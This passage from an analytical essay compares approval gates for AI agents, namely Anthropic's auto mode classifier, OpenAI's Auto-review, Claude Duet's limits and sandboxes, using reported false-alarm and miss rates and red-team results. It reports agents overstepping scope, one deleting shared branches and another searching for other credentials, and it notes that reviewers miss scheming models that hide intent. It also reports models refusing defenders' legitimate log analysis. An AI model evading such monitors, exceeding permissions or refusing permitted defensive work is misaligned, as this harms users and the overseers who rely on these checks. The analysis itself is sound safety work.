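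To measure the reward, a provider could offer similar business customers different default gates at the same price and compare how many sign up and renew. Even a large effect would probably be limited to gates that protect the buyer, because a company with good reason to pay for a check that stops an agent from deleting its own database has much less reason to pay for one that stops the agent from attacking somebody else's.

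## Gates that interrupt less and turn fewer users away

A provider worried about losing customers over approval requests can make them less frequent without removing them. It can send most requests to a second model, ask a person only about serious actions, ask once about a whole plan, or confine the agent so that few of its actions need approval. Nobody has measured how many users any of these measures keeps from leaving, so we have to infer this from how much they interrupt users and what they block.

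### How auto mode handles one action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. **Standing rules apply.** Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and anything the user has pre-approved in a narrow rule. It also allows edits inside the project, because the developer can review those through version control.
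2. **A classifier makes a quick judgement.** Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model, which answers only whether to block. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. **The classifier looks again at what it flagged.** This time it reasons through the case before deciding.
4. **A block sends the agent elsewhere.** The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. If it can't find one, it may ask the user.
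5. **Repeated blocks bring back manual approval.** This happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running where there is nobody to ask, Claude Code ends the session.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has opened. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's explanations nor hostile text in a web page could influence the decision. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of the job it is trying to cancel. A separate scan checks incoming content and warns the agent about text that looks like an attempt to hijack it.

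The classifier also interprets permission narrowly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

This narrowness creates some set-up work. A push to the branch the agent is working on goes through, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks pushes to a company's other repositories and uploads to its cloud storage until someone lists them as trusted.

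### False alarms and misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary use, on dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test | Quick judgement only (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6 | 17 |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8 | 5.7 |

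The second look removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted some extra risk in return for far fewer interruptions. That may be the safer choice, because a reviewer that blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions would interrupt about three times in a session with 40 of them, and some users would switch it off.

The 17 percent figure is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

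About 10 percent of sessions at Gusto include a block, but false alarms could account for almost all of these. If the false-alarm rate is 0.4 percent for each harmless action, a session with 25 such actions has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic calls the Gusto figure evidence that the classifier is useful, and one engineer at Gusto said the blocks he saw made sense.

False alarms cause little disruption if the agent recovers by itself. Anthropic says that a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, and that the developer may never notice it.

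Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a tougher test over two weeks. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

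Most of the improvement seems to carry over to attacks that Anthropic was not shown. On those attacks, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and newly missed about 2 percent of the ones it had previously caught. Those changes would lower a miss rate of 12 percent to just under 8 percent. Neither rate estimates how often the classifier misses in ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find its weak points.

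### From an option to the default

Auto mode launched as an experiment in March. It was available on Team plans, and an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Less than five months later, on 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the next week, and that the company would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

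By December, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for terminal sessions in new versions of Claude Code on all plans. Any comparison between Team and Enterprise customers therefore has to use data from before that change.

In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who ran with all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved each action. Changing the default mainly affects people who were still approving actions by hand, because users who had set a different default, including having the checks off, kept it. The case for the change therefore depends on Anthropic's later finding, from a test with 1,053 paid testers, that few people approve carefully.

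The new default may be less safe for users who did approve actions carefully. They can switch back only if they know the setting has changed, and Anthropic says that users who haven't set their own default receive a notice in the product.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex achieves a similar result by running the agent in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and normally blocks network access. The agent needs approval only to go beyond those limits. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent decides whether to grant that approval.

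Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

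OpenAI reports about 200 times fewer stops than with manual approval, which should almost eliminate users' reason to leave. For the developer with 40 requests per session, that would cut handling time from 400 seconds per session to 2. If switching to a rival product took her 10 hours, she would need 18,000 sessions to recover the time.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
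| What it reviews | Actions that standing rules don't already allow | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, agent's commands | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and tool results |
| When it gives up | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

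The last row doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because each company wrote its own test and artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. Trajectory Labs ran the one test that gave both products the same attacks, and Codex did worse.

The companies also disagree about how much a reviewer should read. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could see the agent's messages and tool results. OpenAI's reviewer sees both and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, can look up missing facts without changing anything. This access should help when the danger depends on a file's contents, but it also exposes the reviewer to more text that the user didn't write.

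Codex limits overrides more than an "always allow" button does. A user can approve an action that the reviewer refused, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it.

### What automated reviewers leave unsolved

An automated reviewer still misses some dangerous actions, and it may lead people to give agents more work. The Nuro engineer, for example, wouldn't have attempted his overnight runs with manual approval. Suppose people miss 86.4 percent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and the classifier misses 17 percent. If agents attempted five times as many dangerous actions because they ran longer and in greater numbers, about as many would get through as before. The factor of five is rough because the two rates come from different tests.

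The classifier's misses matter less to whether displacement cancels the gate's benefit. This estimate assumes that nobody bypasses the gate and that the product users might move to is twice as risky as the original would be without a gate. If the classifier misses 17 percent of dangerous actions, the gate still lowers total risk until about 45 percent of use has left. With a reviewer that missed half, it would do so until a third had left.

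Another objection is that the same company makes both the agent and its reviewer. Anthropic's classifier ran on a Claude model in March, and OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent. A false alarm annoys a customer immediately, whereas a miss may go unnoticed for months, so a company competing for customers has a reason to make its reviewer lenient. Two models from the same company may also make the same mistakes about what is harmless.

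Anthropic and OpenAI have partly answered this. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifier and lets administrators add actions that the classifier must never approve. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets companies adapt it. A company that uses agents can also add a check that its supplier doesn't control. Vorwerck reports that Gusto routes its agents' connections to outside tools through its own software, which restricts what the agents can do.

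Neither design can reliably stop an agent that conceals its purpose. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't protect against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intent, because the model's requests might look harmless. Anthropic points out that its classifier can still catch a deceptive agent because it judges actions regardless of the reasoning behind them, but this works only if the action itself looks wrong.

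Willison (2026), the programmer who wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could do harm. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that a respected security researcher claimed an 80 percent success rate for an attack on auto mode, and agreed with the researcher that agents at risk of attack need a sandbox. The claim is a reason not to treat Anthropic's zero successes in 720 attempts as proof that the problem is solved, though the 80 percent is the researcher's own figure for one attack and doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in general.

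### Asking a person only about serious actions

Anthropic's newer agent, Claude Duet, asks a person about some actions and leaves the rest to an automated check. Duet reads a user's connected accounts, drafts messages and does business tasks while the user is away. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the agent uses the auto mode classifier and opened in October to a waiting list of American subscribers.

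Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes the further limits:

- Duet needs the user's approval to make a payment, delete information or send a message that may be sensitive. The request shows what it wants to do, the content and who would receive it.
- Payments and new accounts need approval every time, so one hurried click can't turn into a standing permission.
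- Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account, even if the user approves.

Anthropic says it will keep adjusting when Duet prompts people for approval, to limit approval fatigue. It hasn't published how often these prompts appear or how many harmful requests people refuse.

Some Claude Code customers have set similar limits themselves. The Nuro engineer reviews comments to other teams by hand, and Garner Health's platform manager set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. A cloud engineer at Gusto checks each action himself when an agent works on production systems. They keep a person involved where a mistake would affect colleagues or customers in ways the developer's version control can't undo.

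A gate on irreversible actions alone would interrupt the developer only about once every three sessions, which leaves her time to decide carefully. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, decisions took a median of 33 seconds with the most informative screen. Even at that pace, she would spend about 11 seconds per session on approvals, compared with 400 seconds if she approved everything.

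Asking a person for approval less often won't by itself make her a good judge. If the classifier misses 17 percent of dangerous actions and she stops 17 percent of those, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, 14 percent of all dangerous actions still get through. If she stops about 76 percent, as the volunteers with the informative screen did, only 4 percent get through. The second result is optimistic because half the requests those volunteers reviewed were malicious.

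Setting up these gates means deciding which actions are serious enough to need approval. A consumer product can come with that decision already made, as Duet does, but a company has to know which of its databases matter and which are scratch copies. If the list of serious actions is too short, dangerous ones go ahead without approval, and if it is too long, users face frequent prompts again.

Once someone has written such a list, Claude Code makes it hard to bypass by accident. An "ask" rule triggers a prompt in every mode, even when the user has turned the other checks off. By default, so do commands that would delete critical folders. A developer can therefore relax approval requirements for routine work while keeping them for the few actions she listed.

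### Approving the plan

Plan approval mostly avoids idle time because the agent asks once, near the start, when the developer is probably still at her desk. She can leave after that. She needs no special set-up, but she has to read the plan, which takes longer than reading one command. For a two-minute task, she might as well skip plan approval.

The number of dangerous actions that plan approval stops is unknown. Users reject far more plans than single commands, but Anthropic's controlled test planted a dangerous command, not a dangerous plan. A plan may also never mention the step that goes wrong. In one real incident that Anthropic lists, an agent met a login error partway through a task and started looking for other credentials, which no one could have refused in advance. Plan approval therefore needs to be combined with a check on individual actions, such as an automated reviewer or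 a sandbox. Where auto mode is available, Claude Code already has the classifier check commands that the agent runs while planning.

### Isolated environments that make approval unnecessary

An isolated environment doesn't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous action. Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do, and notes that any defence based on probabilities will miss something. Willison (2026), praising Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes in May, quotes its example that an agent can't leak passwords and keys that never enter the sandbox, whether through a mistake or an attack.

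Isolation also removes prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced limits on files and network access in Claude Code partly for that reason. In OpenAI's illustration, almost 93 percent of actions ran inside the sandbox without review. Manual approval of the rest would still have interrupted a person 720 times, so a sandbox can remain tiresome if a person must approve every action outside it. OpenAI advises users who get too many requests to make small, specific additions to what the sandbox allows, such as access to one scratch folder, before they make the reviewer less strict.

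The main drawback of sandboxing is maintenance. Anthropic calls it safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. If the developer needs four hours to build an environment that removes all 40 approval requests per session, she recovers the time after 36 sessions. She never recovers it if she also spends seven minutes per session repairing the environment.

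A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the program's file tools and connections to other services run outside it. A container or virtual machine can enclose the whole program. Even then, an agent can leak anything it can read if it has network access, and it can damage the project if it has permission to write to it. Anthropic says that many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in containment, the area where its engineers have worked hardest.

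Providers can take over much of the set-up. In October Anthropic began offering Enterprise customers a version of Claude that moves a task into an isolated cloud environment when it needs to run code, then returns the finished work for review, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026). Duet also works on a cloud computer, and the user's passwords go to its browser without passing through the model. A two-person start-up could get isolation this way without hiring a security engineer. But it would have to send its work to the provider's machines, which a company that chose an open-weight model for privacy may not accept.

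### Verified access for people whose work triggers refusals

None of these designs would have helped Hugging Face's investigators, because the commercial models refused to read the attack logs. A provider can refuse fewer requests from people in that position after checking who they are, as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber does for people who protect computer systems.

Refusals turn away defenders as well as attackers. Such a programme allows more of the defenders to stay, so the people who go elsewhere are more often those the refusals were meant to stop. A provider still has to monitor what verified users do with their access, because verification only establishes who they are.

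Admitting users in time is harder. By CNA's account, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face within eight days of the attack's end. The wait may have been much shorter, since we don't know when Hugging Face applied. Eight days would be reasonable for a researcher planning next month's work, but Hugging Face finished its analysis with GLM-5.2 in hours.

Defenders therefore have to be admitted before they need access, but many organisations won't think of applying until someone has attacked them. Defenders may also have to apply to each provider separately. Anthropic's Claude models refused Hugging Face's work, and admission to OpenAI's programme did not change what they would refuse. Providers could reduce these problems by recognising one another's checks or by keeping staff ready to admit victims during an attack, although a hurried check is more likely to let in the wrong person.

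Hanna Foerster pointed out that special access is harder to get for offensive research, so people who study attacks can be left out even when they apply early. A student without a security employer may have little to show a provider except her own account of her intentions. She can use open-weight models without proving those intentions, so we should expect people like her to keep using them.

Verified users may still face limits on what their agents do. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a change to Codex for models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. When a user selects one of these models, Codex by default lets it change files only in its workspace and makes it ask before going further. Auto-review handles the request where available, and otherwise the user does.
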